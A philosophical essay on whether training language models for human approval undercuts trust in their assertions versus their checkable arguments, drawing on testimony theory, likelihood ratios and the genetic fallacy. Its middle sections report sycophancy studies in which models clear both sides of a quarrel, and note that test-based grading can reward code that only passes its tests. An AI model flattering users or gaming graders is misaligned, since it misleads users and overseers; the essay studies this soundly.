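# Debunking a Model's Testimony and Debunking Its Arguments

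## What is the difference between taking a model's word and checking its argument?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text after training on a very large body of writing. Companies that turn these models into chatbots also train them to produce replies that people, or a program imitating people's ratings, prefer. People often prefer a reply because it is correct, but they may also prefer it because it agrees with them or sounds confident, and the training rewards the reply either way. Someone could therefore make a debunking argument, which claims that a belief or assertion lacks support because the process that produced it does not track the truth. Philosophers have long disputed such arguments about moral and religious belief. A debunking argument about a language model could target its bare assertions, the reasons it gives for them, or both.

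Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether 2,047 is prime, meaning that the only whole numbers that divide it evenly are 1 and itself, and the chatbot replies that it is not. The person might have expected it to be prime, because 2,047 is 2 to the power 11, minus 1, and the same calculation with the smaller prime exponents 2, 3, 5 and 7 gives 3, 7, 31 and 127, which are all prime. Someone who believes the answer only because of the chatbot's reply has accepted testimony, which is an assertion believed because a person or system made it.

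Then a second line appears: 23 × 89 = 2,047. Twenty 89s make 1,780, three more make 267, and the total is 2,047. This is a checkable argument, one whose premises and steps a reader can assess without relying on whoever offers it. Finding the two factors by hand takes some searching, which the model has spared the reader. Confirming them takes one multiplication, and after that it doesn't matter where the factors came from.

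### Telling and showing

Philosophers drew this distinction for human speakers well before chatbots existed. In "What Is It to Believe Someone?" (1979), G. E. M. Anscombe asked what it is to believe a person, as opposed to a proposition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe*, she pointed out that you can believe what someone says without believing them. You may have believed it already, or you may think the speaker is both misinformed and trying to deceive you. A man who wrongly thinks 2,047 is prime, and wants to mislead you about it, will tell you that it is not prime. If you know both facts about him, you can safely conclude that it is not prime without trusting him.

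*Can We Measure Trust in Knowledge Acquisition?*, Yamaguchi's discussion of Anscombe's views on teaching, describes a related case. Blue Christmas crackers hold true messages and red ones hold false messages. Smith knows this and Jones does not. Jones pulls a blue cracker and reads the slip aloud. Smith accepts the message, but only because it came from a blue cracker, so Smith does not thereby believe Jones. Facts about a language model's training are like facts about a cracker's color. They concern where the message came from, and they can raise or lower a reader's confidence in it before the reader considers whether the speaker is honest.

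Testimony is still a good way to learn. Anscombe held that "the greater part of our knowledge of reality" rests on believing what others have taught and told us. She did not think that a speaker needs first-hand knowledge. Someone who reports eating an apple this morning is, in her phrase, "a total original authority" on the matter. Most teachers are not such authorities on most of what they teach, but as Yamaguchi quotes her, their pupils believe them and acquire information all the same. So the fact that a language model has never seen an apple does not settle whether its word is worth anything. Giving up a model's word would also mean losing a lot, because much of what people ask chatbots for (a date, a dosage, what a statute provides) comes back as a bare assertion.

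Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, drew the same distinction from the speaker's side, separating telling someone something from "deliberately and openly letting someone know" it. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist on a dish, he intends her to believe that John is dead and to recognise that intention, yet he has not told her that John is dead. Grice showed what is missing by comparing two pictures. In one case he shows Mr. X a photograph of another man being too familiar with Mrs. X, and in the other he draws the scene and shows Mr. X the drawing. The photograph would arouse Mr. X's suspicions even if he came across it by accident, but the drawing has its effect only if he takes it as an attempt to inform him rather than as a doodle. On this account, telling works through the audience's recognition of what the speaker intends, while showing does not depend on that recognition.

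Grice was developing a theory of meaning, and "23 × 89 = 2,047" is meaningful in a way that he thought a photograph is not. But the two are alike in what convinces the audience. The bare verdict "not prime" is like the drawing, because it gives a reader grounds for belief only if something supports it. The factors are like the photograph once the reader has multiplied them.

In a less comfortable case from the same paper, a man leaves someone else's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that the detective will suspect its owner. The detective takes nobody's word and reasons from the handkerchief itself, but he goes wrong because another person chose what he would find. So someone who is shown evidence doesn't have to rely on the speaker's sincerity, but may still rely on the speaker's choice of what to show.

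Two later philosophers gave the speaker a larger role. Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, argues that a speaker makes an utterance a reason for belief by openly assuming responsibility for its truth, and that this reason differs in kind from ordinary evidence. *Telling as Inviting to Trust* (Hinchman, 2005) contrasts two ways a speaker can entitle a hearer to a belief. The speaker can influence the evidence available to the hearer, who remains responsible for the belief, or can invite the hearer's trust and take on a burden in return. Graham (2020), reviewing Moran's book, gives the example of Sang-Hee, who mentions that the store closes early tonight, and a listener who rearranges his plans as a result. On Moran's view, the listener has Sang-Hee's assurance as a reason to believe her, in addition to the fact that people like her tend to be right about stores.

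A chatbot probably can't give anyone an assurance. Its maker may be liable for some of its errors, but that is different from a speaker vouching for what they say. If Moran and Hinchman are right about telling, a model may never tell anyone anything in the full sense, and a person who relies on its bare outputs is treating them more like a thermometer reading. Other philosophers think of all testimony in roughly this way, as a sign that correlates with the truth. The word "testimony", in the broad sense of an assertion accepted because a speaker or system made it, covers both views. The worry about training also arises on both, since there is little reason to rely on an assurance that nobody vouches for or a sign that appears regardless of the facts.

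Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, apply the distinction to AI systems that give moral advice, calling its two sides deference and inspiration. Deference means believing something because the source says so, rather than because of the reasons it gives. In their example, Rahij notices rain while he and Sonja are deciding whether to go for a walk. He can tell her that it is raining and have her rely on him, or he can point at the window and let her look. If Sonja defers and later finds that Rahij is unreliable, she has reason to doubt everything she learned by deferring to him. If she looked out of the window, his unreliability gives her no reason to doubt what she saw.

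Landes and colleagues go further and hold that inspiration can work even when the source is ignorant or insincere. In their example, Sonja is a biologist who has a running joke with Rahij in which each greets the other by announcing a blunder in the other's latest statistics. When Rahij makes the joke, Sonja thinks back over her draft and realises she did make a mistake. She has learned something true from a remark that neither of them took seriously. Landes and colleagues conclude that people can learn from a language model's output even if the model doesn't believe it or produce it sincerely.

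The example proves that this can happen, but it is a favourable case. Rahij's joke contains no reasoning, so Sonja supplies all of it, on a subject she knows well. A chatbot's argument usually arrives complete, and the reader may do no more than follow it. Landes and colleagues also acknowledge that inspiration is limited by the learner's patience, knowledge and abilities. For example, no one today can check with Constantine XI whether he was emperor when Constantinople fell.

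### What a single reply contains

A model's reply usually contains both testimony and argument. Suppose a homeowner asks a model whether to refinance a mortgage, and it says yes, because the new loan costs $3,000 in fees and saves $150 a month, so it pays for itself in 20 months. The homeowner can look up the two premises, the fee and the monthly saving, in the lender's offer or simply accept them. Anyone can check the division of 3,000 by 150. The step from "pays for itself in 20 months" to "worth doing" fails if the homeowner plans to sell within the year. By stopping there, the model also implies that it has left out nothing important, but the new loan may run ten years longer than the old one. A homeowner who confirms the division and accepts the rest has checked one step of the argument and taken the model's word for the others.

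An arithmetic argument can mislead in the same way. Suppose the model had instead replied that 2,047 is prime because none of 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19 divides it. A careful reader tries all eight divisions and finds a remainder every time. Every premise is true, but the conclusion is false, because the list stops just before 23, which does divide 2,047. The test has to cover every prime up to the square root of the number, here a little over 45, and a reader who doesn't know this can check everything on the page and still come away with a false belief.

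So whether an argument can be checked depends on both the reader and the argument's structure. Multiplying 23 by 89 is enough to prove that 2,047 is not prime. A list of failed divisions proves that a number is prime only if the list is complete, and the reader can't tell that from the divisions listed. Most arguments people care about, including the one about the mortgage, are more like the list, because the reader can't tell from the points given whether any are missing.

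### How training for approval works

The usual form of training for approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The developer first has a model generate two or more replies to the same prompt, and a rater marks the one they prefer. The later steps all rely on a large collection of these choices.

In the next step the developer trains a second program, called a reward model, to predict the raters' choices. The reward model gives each reply a score. In the standard version, the gap between the scores of replies A and B fixes the predicted chance that a rater picks A:

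P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two replies have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50%. A lead of 1 raises the chance for the higher-scoring reply to about 73%, and a lead of 3 to about 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The reward model can then score replies that no rater has seen, so in the last step the developer can use a great many generated replies to adjust the language model, making high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The developer usually adds a penalty to keep the model from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

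The formula has no term for truth, so correctness can affect the reward only through the raters' choices. Suppose one candidate reply contains the factors of 2,047 and another contains the claim that it is prime because it continues the series 3, 7, 31, 127. A rater who multiplies the factors will choose the first reply. A rater in a hurry may prefer the pattern, and the reward model will learn from that choice in the same way. Developers also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, where a false factorisation earns no reward. This helps with arithmetic and much computer code, but no program can check advice about a marriage or a reading of *Hamlet* in this way.

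Philosophers call a process truth-insensitive if it would have produced the same output had that output been false. For example, if a chatbot's reply is that a store closes at six, the process behind it is truth-insensitive if the reply would still have been six had the store closed at eight and everything else, including the user's question, stayed the same. This test can't be applied directly to mathematics, because 2,047 could not have been prime, but one can compare similar cases instead. If a user hints that a number is composite (not prime), and the reply is "not prime" for both 2,047 and 2,053, which is prime, the output is following the hint.

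A truth-insensitive process can still produce many true statements. The reply about 2,047, for example, is correct. Suppose the manufacturer adds a green cracker to the blue and red ones and chooses its slips because customers enjoyed them. Some of the slips will be true, but a reader who knows only how the manufacturer chose them has no reason to believe any particular one.

### Defeaters and likelihood ratios

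A defeater is a reason that takes away the support for a belief. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that your evidence doesn't support the conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is true. Suppose you believe that 2,047 is not prime because you read it in a chatbot's reply. A printed table that mistakenly listed 2,047 as prime would rebut your belief. Learning that the chatbot outputs "composite" whenever the user seems to expect it would undercut your belief. You would have no new reason to think that 2,047 is prime, but you would be back where you were before you asked.

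Debunking arguments about training are undercutting arguments. The bare facts of RLHF aren't enough to establish how such an argument works in detail or how much weight it can remove from a model's word. But we can express what undercutting does simply, using the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. You update on the evidence by multiplying your prior odds for the claim by this ratio.

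Suppose a reader is undecided about whether 2,047 is prime, at odds of 1 to 1, and can ask either of two imaginary models. For numbers of this size, the first model outputs "not prime" for 90 of every 100 composites and 10 of every 100 primes. The ratio is 90/10, or 9, so that answer raises the reader's odds that 2,047 is composite to 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. The second model follows the user's hints. When the user seems to expect a composite number, it outputs "not prime" for 95 of every 100 composites and 95 of every 100 primes. The ratio is 95/95, or 1, so the reader stays at 50%. The second model is right about composites more often than the first, but its answer gives the reader no evidence, because a model's answer supports a claim only if the model gives it more often when the claim is true than when it is false.

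Suppose the second model also supplies the factors. The reader multiplies 23 by 89 and gets 2,047. A prime can't be the product of two whole numbers greater than 1, so 2,047 is not prime unless the reader multiplied incorrectly. The model's habit of following hints doesn't affect the calculation. This reasoning underlies the charge that debunkers of a model's arguments commit a genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim or argument by its origin when the origin has no bearing on its merit.

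The mortgage case is less clear. The homeowner has checked a division, perhaps looked up a fee, and found the whole argument persuasive. But the training favoured replies that people find persuasive, and it may have done so whether or not those replies left out something like the ten extra years. If the training history defeats the model's word, does it also defeat the model's argument?

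## How does training for approval undercut a model's word?

Much of the case against a model's arguments rests on the case against its word. The fact that a model was trained for approval doesn't by itself settle what a reader may believe. The case against its word needs further premises, which philosophers who worried about the origins of moral beliefs have already worked out.

### The argument, premise by premise

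*Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (Kahane, 2011) examines the idea that natural selection explains some of our moral beliefs and thereby removes their justification. Kahane identifies a general form of argument behind this idea, with two premises. The first is the causal premise that some process explains why a person believes a claim. The second is that the process is "off track", Kahane's term for one that does not track the truth. If both premises are true, the belief is unjustified. The simplest example is someone who decides what to believe by flipping a coin. A more familiar one is a doting mother who thinks that whatever her son does is admirable, and who would have thought so had he done the opposite.

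For a language model the argument runs as follows, with p standing for any claim:

1. The model asserted p because its training favoured replies that raters like.
2. Whether raters like a reply that asserts p does not depend on whether p is true.
3. So a reader whose only reason to believe p is that the model asserted it is not justified in believing p.

The argument moves from premises about the model's history to a conclusion about the reader. Kahane was mostly thinking of people whose own biology or upbringing had shaped their beliefs, but the argument also works when a belief is passed on by testimony. If a friend tells you the train leaves at noon, and you then find out your friend picked the time by flipping a coin, your belief is no better justified than your friend's.

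It matters whether the reader knows how the model was trained. As Kahane notes, on some views of justification a person can be justified in a belief that came from an off-track process so long as they are unaware of it. Once they find out, they are no longer justified on any plausible view. So someone who has never heard of RLHF may be entitled to take a chatbot's word when a better-informed neighbour is not, which is how undercutting defeaters generally work.

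Like any undercutting defeater, this one leaves open whether p is true, so it can apply to both sides of a dispute. If a chatbot tells one user that rent control works and another that it fails, and each user's evident politics explain the reply, then neither reply supports its user's belief, and neither user has learned anything about rent control.

Premise 2 is harder to pin down, because "does not track the truth" can mean several things. In a seminar handout, *Genealogical Debunking Arguments*, Srinivasan (2015) separates the main versions. In one, the process that produced the belief is insensitive to the truth. In another, you could easily have gone wrong in a similar case. For example, Johnny correctly guesses that 9 + 8 = 17, but he doesn't know it, because he would have got 9 + 10 wrong. In a third, which goes back to the philosopher Gilbert Harman, the best explanation of the belief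 doesn't mention its truth.

Each version has its critics. Srinivasan lists the objection that two things can vary together although neither causes the other, which matters a good deal for language models. Her example is rainfall in the Amazon and a Dutch commodity market, which might track each other because the same mathematical structure governs both. Raters' approval could also track the truth indirectly, for instance because raters look things up. The likelihood ratio is useful here because it doesn't require specifying how approval and truth are connected.

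### How much support goes

Suppose a model asserts p 90% of the time when p is true. If it also asserts p 90% of the time when p is false, its word is no better evidence than that of the imaginary model that followed hints about 2,047. If it asserts p only 30% of the time when p is false, the assertion is three times as likely when p is true as when it is false, and a reader who began at even odds moves to 3 to 1, or 75%.

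A model's assertion of p counts as evidence against p only if the model asserts p more often when p is false than when it is true. If it asserted p 30% of the time when p was true and 90% of the time when p was false, the likelihood ratio would be one third, and a reader who started at 50% should drop to 25%. Nothing in training for approval suggests a general pattern like that, since people don't prefer replies for being false. A reader who discovers that a model flatters its users therefore shouldn't conclude the opposite of whatever it asserted.

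Usually the reader won't know which sort of model they have. Suppose they think it equally likely that the model asserts p 90% of the time or 30% of the time when p is false. On average it asserts a false p 60% of the time, so the ratio is 90/60, or 1.5, and the reader ends up 60% confident in p. A suspicion about training therefore removes part of the support, in proportion to how seriously the reader takes it. It would remove all the support only if the reader were sure that the ratio was 1, though debunkers sometimes write as if the training history were enough.

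The damage also depends on what the model asserts. Suppose a model praises 90% of good drafts and 80% of weak ones. Praise is then only about 1.1 times as likely for a good draft as for a weak one, so it is almost no evidence of quality. But the model criticises 10% of good drafts and 20% of weak ones, so criticism is twice as likely for a weak draft. A writer who knows this can ignore the praise but take the criticism fairly seriously.

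### Which part of the training produced the answer?

Premise 1 requires more than it seems to, because the full history of any belief contains factors unrelated to its truth. Kahane observes that if Einstein had had greater musical talent, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe the theory of relativity, and that this does nothing to discredit his belief. A debunking argument works only if the off-track process leaves no room for one that tracks the truth. Developers train a model in more than one way, and some of those ways leave room for a truth-tracking process.

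In the first and largest stage of training, a model learns from human text. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) uses fever measurement to explain what a model can inherit from that text. Over a long time, people adjusted their thermometers, calibration standards and thresholds to one another, and their writing reflects those corrections. A model trained on that writing can reproduce the result without ever using a thermometer. Reynolds calls this derivative answerability, meaning that the facts constrain the output, but only through corrections that people made before training.

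This link is strongest where many people have written about a subject and had reason to correct each other. It weakens for obscure or recent matters, because after training ends the model can get new facts only from a search or some other tool. It can also fail where a kind of writing has a recognisable form. For example, a model may produce a plausible citation because it fits the usual format, without checking whether the work exists. Reynolds compares two sources for the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". The sentence means the same thing in both cases, but logs and standards can expose an error only if it comes from a calibrated instrument, not if a model working from text alone produced it because such numbers fit the genre.

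Training for approval adds a link to the truth only through the raters' judgments, and that link is weak when raters have little to go on except how a reply reads. Reynolds therefore predicts that feedback from human preferences should improve how well a model fits the conversation before it makes the model more answerable to the facts. This prediction comes from theory, but there is some direct evidence about what raters reward. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared the preferred and rejected replies in rating datasets that developers use for training. Among replies to requests for advice, 38% of the preferred ones validated the user's feelings or perspective, against 33% of the rejected ones. Preferred replies were also somewhat more likely to be indirect (58% against 54%), but no more likely to accept the user's framing of the situation.

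These gaps are small, and a reply can be both kind and correct. But over many thousands of choices, a slight preference among raters could become a strong habit in the model. The ratings don't show how often this happens, so finding out requires examining the finished model.

When developers train a model on problems that a program can mark, flattery isn't rewarded, and premise 2 is false or close to it. But the link to truth is only as good as the marking. A program that compares only final answers also rewards a right answer reached by bad reasoning, and tests reward any code that passes them, even if it fails on other inputs. Running code while answering a user is a separate safeguard. Reynolds points out that a model that runs its function, reads the error message and revises has a way to correct mistakes as it works, while one that writes the function in a single attempt does not, even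 when the function happens to work.

So the argument's success varies with the question. If a user asks for the capital of Australia, a model will probably output "Canberra" because people have written it so often, in which case premise 1 fails. If a user asks whether their novel is ready for publishers, the model has no body of corrected text about that novel, and no program ever graded the answer, so approval may explain most of the reply. The training text and the training for approval can also favor different answers to the same question. If a user writes "It's Sydney, isn't it?", the model can simply agree, so the ratio may be much lower than for the plain question.

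### Answers that change with the user's side

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its users. Much of the early work tested for it on questions with known answers, by stating a wrong answer in the prompt and checking whether the model adopted it. Cheng and colleagues wanted a test for personal conflicts, which have no agreed answers to check against. They used a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, and other users vote. The researchers took 1,591 posts whose writers had been judged not to be in the wrong, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o retell each quarrel from the other party's side. Then they asked 11 models only for a verdict on each version.

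On average the models cleared both narrators in 48% of the pairs. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, and 68% for the small open model Llama-3-8B. A model that clears both narrators is like the doting mother, except that it favors both sides. Its verdict seems best explained by who told the story.

The rate also limits how much evidence such a verdict can provide. If the voters were right, a model that clears both narrators in 48% of pairs must clear at least 48% of the narrators who were at fault, and it can't clear more than 100% of those who weren't. The likelihood ratio of "you were not in the wrong" is therefore at most 100/48, or about 2.1. Someone who began at even odds that the narrator was not at fault could become at most 68% confident of it.

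Those models are now old. In the spring of 2026, Klem and Peters (2026) ran the same kind of test on newer models, using 1,000 pairs, in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*. They sent every prompt through both the programming interface (API) for developers and the public websites. The same division, applied to their rates, gives the ceilings in the table.

| Model | Cleared both sides, API | Ceiling on ratio | Cleared both sides, website | Ceiling on ratio |
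|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 9.0 | 20.9% | 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 4.5 | 38.3% | 2.6 |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 4.9 | 44.6% | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 1.2 | 43.0% | 2.3 |

Three of the four models cleared both sides much more often on the website, and DeepSeek's did so much less often. Chance variation can't explain much of this, since 91% of the website results were the same in all three repetitions. This complicates premise 1, because if the same model, or at least a model with the same name, gives such different results in two places, its training can't be the whole explanation. Companies add instructions and other features to their consumer products, and Klem and Peters could not determine which of these made the difference. A debunker would do better to blame the whole system that produced the reply, including whatever the company added after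 training.

The verdicts might reflect leniency rather than flattery, since a judge who hardly ever blames anyone would also clear both sides. The ceiling would be the same, because an acquittal from such a judge is weak evidence too. A more serious worry is that GPT-4o may have made the second narrator more sympathetic in the retelling than the real one had been. If so, some of the double acquittals were reasonable and the true ceiling is higher. Klem and Peters point out that the voters are one online community and not an authority on right and wrong.

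Still, the two-sided verdicts are better evidence than the rest of the benchmark. Both teams had GPT-4o grade the replies for validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing. Cheng and colleagues reported that its grades matched the majority of their human annotators at least 83% of the time. In the later check by Klem and Peters, its grades matched only 64% to 73% of the time, even on replies where two annotators agreed. GPT-4o found uncritical acceptance of the user's framing in 52% of those replies, compared with 30% for the annotators.

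Results from quarrels also don't carry over to other subjects. Gemini did worst on an earlier benchmark of factual sycophancy but best in the tests by Cheng and colleagues. Training on other material may help, but the evidence comes from only one model, which is too few to rely on. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), a five-week course project that audited the benchmark, found less moral sycophancy in DeepSeek R1, a model built to reason at length before answering.

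### Can a track record restore the model's word?

The ceilings in the table came from counting verdicts, which didn't require knowing how the models were trained. One could therefore reply to the debunker that training history is a reason to expect a poor ratio when nobody has measured it, but that a measurement should replace that expectation. If a model asserts 90 of 100 true claims and 30 of 100 false ones on a fair test, its word has a ratio of 3 on claims of that kind, whatever its developers rewarded.

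Reliabilists, who hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, will welcome this. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) similarly hold that an AI system's outputs are justified if it reliably tracks the truth, even if it doesn't understand truth or intend anything. They would base trust in such systems partly on demonstrated competence.

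A good track record can be a reason to trust a model's word, but many records that look reassuring are not. Suppose a model asserts p 90% of the time whether or not p is true, and people use it in a field where 90% of the claims they ask about are true. Nine out of ten of its assertions will be correct, but each is worthless as evidence, because a reader who knew the field would have been 90% confident anyway. A useful record has to show how the model responds when a claim is false. It also has to come from similar questions in similar conditions, since a record gathered through the API may not hold on the website. Finally, someone other than satisfied users has to judge whether the answers are correct, because even a million approving ratings would show only that training for approval had worked.

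The reply does defeat one popular diagnosis. In the 2024 paper *ChatGPT is Bullshit*, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that a language model's output is bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speech produced without concern for whether it is true. That may be so, but speech produced without that concern can still tend to be true. A television forecaster who cares only about ratings will have to forecast well if viewers switch channels after a wrong forecast. This depends on the audience being able to catch errors. Viewers find out the next day whether it rained, whereas someone who rates a chatbot's advice on a divorce may never learn how it turned out.

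Another reply puts the burden on readers, who needn't believe everything. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, works out how far this could go. Let a be the share of a system's outputs that are true, and b the probability that a reader judges an output correctly, accepting it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. Then the share of the reader's resulting beliefs that are true is

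ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

With a at 60% and b at 90%, this comes to 93%. A mediocre source and a sharp reader together produce mostly true beliefs.

But the formula uses one figure, b, for both true and false outputs, and training for approval threatens the reader's ability to reject the false ones in particular. A false reply that the rater accepts is rewarded as much as a true one, and in at least one experiment evaluators accepted more wrong answers after such training. Suppose the reader still accepts 90% of true outputs but now also accepts 60% of false ones. The share of the reader's beliefs that are true falls to 69%, not much better than if the reader believed everything. Iizuka also cautioned that nobody yet knew whether AI systems show signs of saying something false, as people do. Where the filter does work, it depends heavily on the reader's own knowledge, so the belief no longer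 rests on the model's word alone.

### Does it matter whether models can testify?

Some philosophers argue that a model cannot testify at all, so there is no testimony for training to undercut. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds three assumptions behind this view. A testifier must intend to convey something, must be open to assessment as a rational and responsible agent, and must be the kind of thing that one can trust and not merely rely on. On this view, conversational AI systems meet none of these requirements. Freiman would keep the requirements for people and add a separate category, "AI-testimony", for statements that a system generates without a person directly involved and that seem to the hearer much like human speech.

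Freiman also reports an example from Elizabeth Fricker, who calls automated announcements at railway stations "fake testimony". Fricker nevertheless thinks that a passenger who finds out that the voice is automated still has grounds for believing the announcement. That seems right, because the system presumably gets its times from the actual trains. But if the passenger learned that the railway chooses its announcements to keep people on the platform calm, she would lose those grounds, whether we call the announcement testimony, fake testimony or a reading.

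Treating the model as an instrument doesn't avoid the problem either. On Ernest Sosa's account of instruments, as Iizuka presents it, a belief based on a thermometer is justified only if the thermometer is reliable in the situation and the user has a non-arbitrary basis for assuming so, such as a run of good results or someone else's word. No real instrument is perfectly accurate, but we allow for that by rounding, as when we read a clock as "about five to two". Rounding couldn't correct for a thermometer that drifted toward whatever temperature its owner hoped for.

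### Reports that only the model could make

When a model's word is unreliable on an ordinary subject, users can usually check another source, for example by looking up a date or reading a statute. A model's reports about itself are harder to replace. Users ask chatbots whether they are sure, how they arrived at an answer, whether they have really read the attached file, and sometimes whether they have feelings. We mostly settle such questions about people by asking them.

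*Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (Perez and Long, 2023) argued that what the language models of the time said about their inner states was not usable evidence. A model might output "I want a glass of water" because people write such things, so nobody should infer that it wants water. Human raters could make these self-reports even less reliable by rewarding or penalising claims about inner states. If a developer trains a model to deny that it has feelings, the denial is as poor a guide to whether it has them as a claim to have them would have been.

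Perez and Long proposed building a track record. Developers would train a model on many questions about itself whose answers people can check, such as how likely it is to get a certain problem right, while limiting the incentives that bias its replies. If the model learned to answer from its own internal states, the ability might extend to questions that nobody can check. Researchers could look for signs of this by testing whether answers stay consistent across contexts and similar models, and by examining the model's internal workings. Perez and Long were not confident that the proposal would succeed. Extending trust to the uncheckable questions is difficult because a good record on the checkable ones supports the model's other answers only if the same ability produces both. This hardly matters for reports of confidence, which anyone with an answer key can score, but it is crucial for reports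 of pain, which nobody can check that way.

A model's opinion of its own values raises a similar difficulty. In January 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Claude's Constitution*, a long account of the character and conduct it wants from them. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that the document plays a crucial role in training. They explain its rules because they want Claude to understand the reasons for them and ideally to agree. Several Claude models are among the listed authors.

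Suppose a Claude model is asked about the constitution and outputs an endorsement. If the training worked as intended, that output would be about as likely even if the constitution contained serious mistakes, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The endorsement is evidence that the training worked, but very little evidence that the values are right. Askell and colleagues expect that some of their current thinking will later look misguided, perhaps deeply so, and the model's agreement can't show them which parts. An objection would be more informative, because the training pushed against it, unless raters had also rewarded a show of independence.

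## Is it a genetic fallacy to reject an argument because a model was trained to give it?

Training for approval can make a model's word much weaker support for a claim, especially where raters could not easily spot a wrong answer. Many people would dismiss the model's arguments on the same grounds. The usual objection is that this commits the genetic fallacy. Puchner gives a version of this charge specific to machines in *Words, words, words*. After he published an essay on AI from the point of view of the humanities, several people who hated its argument attacked it by claiming that an AI had written it. He calls this the "ad machinam fallacy", a new species of ad hominem in which critics discredit an argument by attacking who, or what, wrote it.

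Whether such critics reason badly depends on what they conclude from the supposed authorship. Calling their reasoning a genetic fallacy doesn't settle the question, because logicians have used that name for several different mistakes.

### How the fallacy got its name

People criticised beliefs for their origins long before anyone called it a fallacy. Srinivasan, in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, quotes the Greek philosopher Xenophanes, who remarked that if horses and cattle could paint, they would paint gods that looked like horses and cattle. He was implying that the Greeks believed in human-looking gods only because they were human. The remark seems to damage Greek theology, but as Srinivasan points out, it is consistent with the gods looking human.

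The philosopher Mortimer Adler complained in 1926 of a "fallacy of genetic interpretation" in a popular history of philosophy. Srinivasan credits the modern term to Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel, who described two genetic fallacies in a 1934 logic textbook. One is to mistake logical order for order in time, as when someone assumes that whatever is simplest in theory came first in history. Cohen and Nagel had in mind stories about what "primitive man" must have done, such as founding government by an original contract. The other is to suppose that the history of a science, an art or an institution can replace an analysis of its logical structure. A reader who recounts how a model was trained, but never examines the premises of its argument, makes something close to this second mistake.

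Hans Reichenbach drew a similar distinction in a 1938 book. He separated the "context of discovery", which covers how someone came to think of a theory, from the "context of justification", which covers how well the evidence supports it. Srinivasan notes that he wrote the book in Istanbul after losing his post in Berlin, and that he seems to have wanted an answer to the Nazis, who condemned theories of "Jewish origin", including his own. Cases like this make the charge of genetic fallacy persuasive, because a theory in physics is no worse for having come from someone the government despises.

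Later definitions focused more on how people judge individual claims. Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, quotes Abraham Kaplan's definition, in which the mistake is judging an assertion by its source rather than by "the evidence or argument available for it". On this definition, someone who judges a bare assertion by its source commits no fallacy if the source is the only evidence available.

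Textbooks also disagree about whether the genetic fallacy covers any evaluation of an idea by its origins or only rejection, as Klement (2002) finds in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*. Morris Engel defined it as an attempt to discredit a conclusion by its source, but the reason he gave for calling this a fallacy was that an idea's origin is irrelevant to its viability. If that were right, it would be just as fallacious to trust an argument because a careful company had built the model. Few defenders of AI arguments would want to give up that reason for trust, and they don't have to, because origins are often relevant.

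### When origins are good evidence

Klement gives a simple pattern of reasoning from a belief's origin that nobody should call a fallacy. Someone believes a claim, a reliable process produced the belief, and so the claim is probably true. If a person with good eyesight looks at a mat in daylight from a few feet away and believes there is a cat on it, there probably is. You don't have to accept any particular theory of knowledge to see that this is good reasoning.

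It is much harder to argue from a belief's origin that the belief is false. Klement says the process that produced it has to be "anti-reliable", meaning it produces false beliefs much more often than true ones. Such processes are rare, but one of Klement's examples is teenagers' determination to believe the opposite of whatever their parents believe.

Klement is most interested in reasoning that infers that a belief is true from the fact that someone holds it. Suppose you are sure that the 2004 Olympics will be in Athens but can't remember where you learned it. You know that you don't form such beliefs at random, so the best explanation is that you read it somewhere dependable, and you conclude that it is true. This reasoning relies on a claim about the belief's origin, so a critic may attack that claim. If the critic can show that you dreamed it, your argument fails, although the games may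 still be in Athens.

Believing a claim on a model's word works the same way, since it assumes that the model gave its reply partly because the claim is true. Training for approval offers a different explanation, and pointing this out is a fair answer because the argument already depended on where the reply came from. The proof from the factors of 2,047 has no premise about origins, so the same answer doesn't work against it.

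Some philosophers think the whole idea of a genetic fallacy is mistaken. In *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy*, on the Blog of the APA, Boudry begins with a case where origins clearly don't matter. Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public places, and the tobacco industry later used this to argue against bans elsewhere, but the evidence that smoking is harmful doesn't depend on the Nazis. Similarly, it doesn't matter if you were drunk when you came to believe that there is no largest prime number, as long as you have the proof at hand.

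Boudry thinks such cases are unusual. At a Ouija board séance, people rest their hands on a cup, and it spells out words although nobody feels that they are steering it. Psychologists have found that the participants unknowingly move it with tiny muscle movements. It would be odd to call this finding irrelevant to whether ghosts exist, though it doesn't prove that they don't. Boudry concludes that there is no principled distinction between reasons for a belief and causal explanations of it, and that a belief's origins are irrelevant only when someone has a "rock-solid independent justification" for it.

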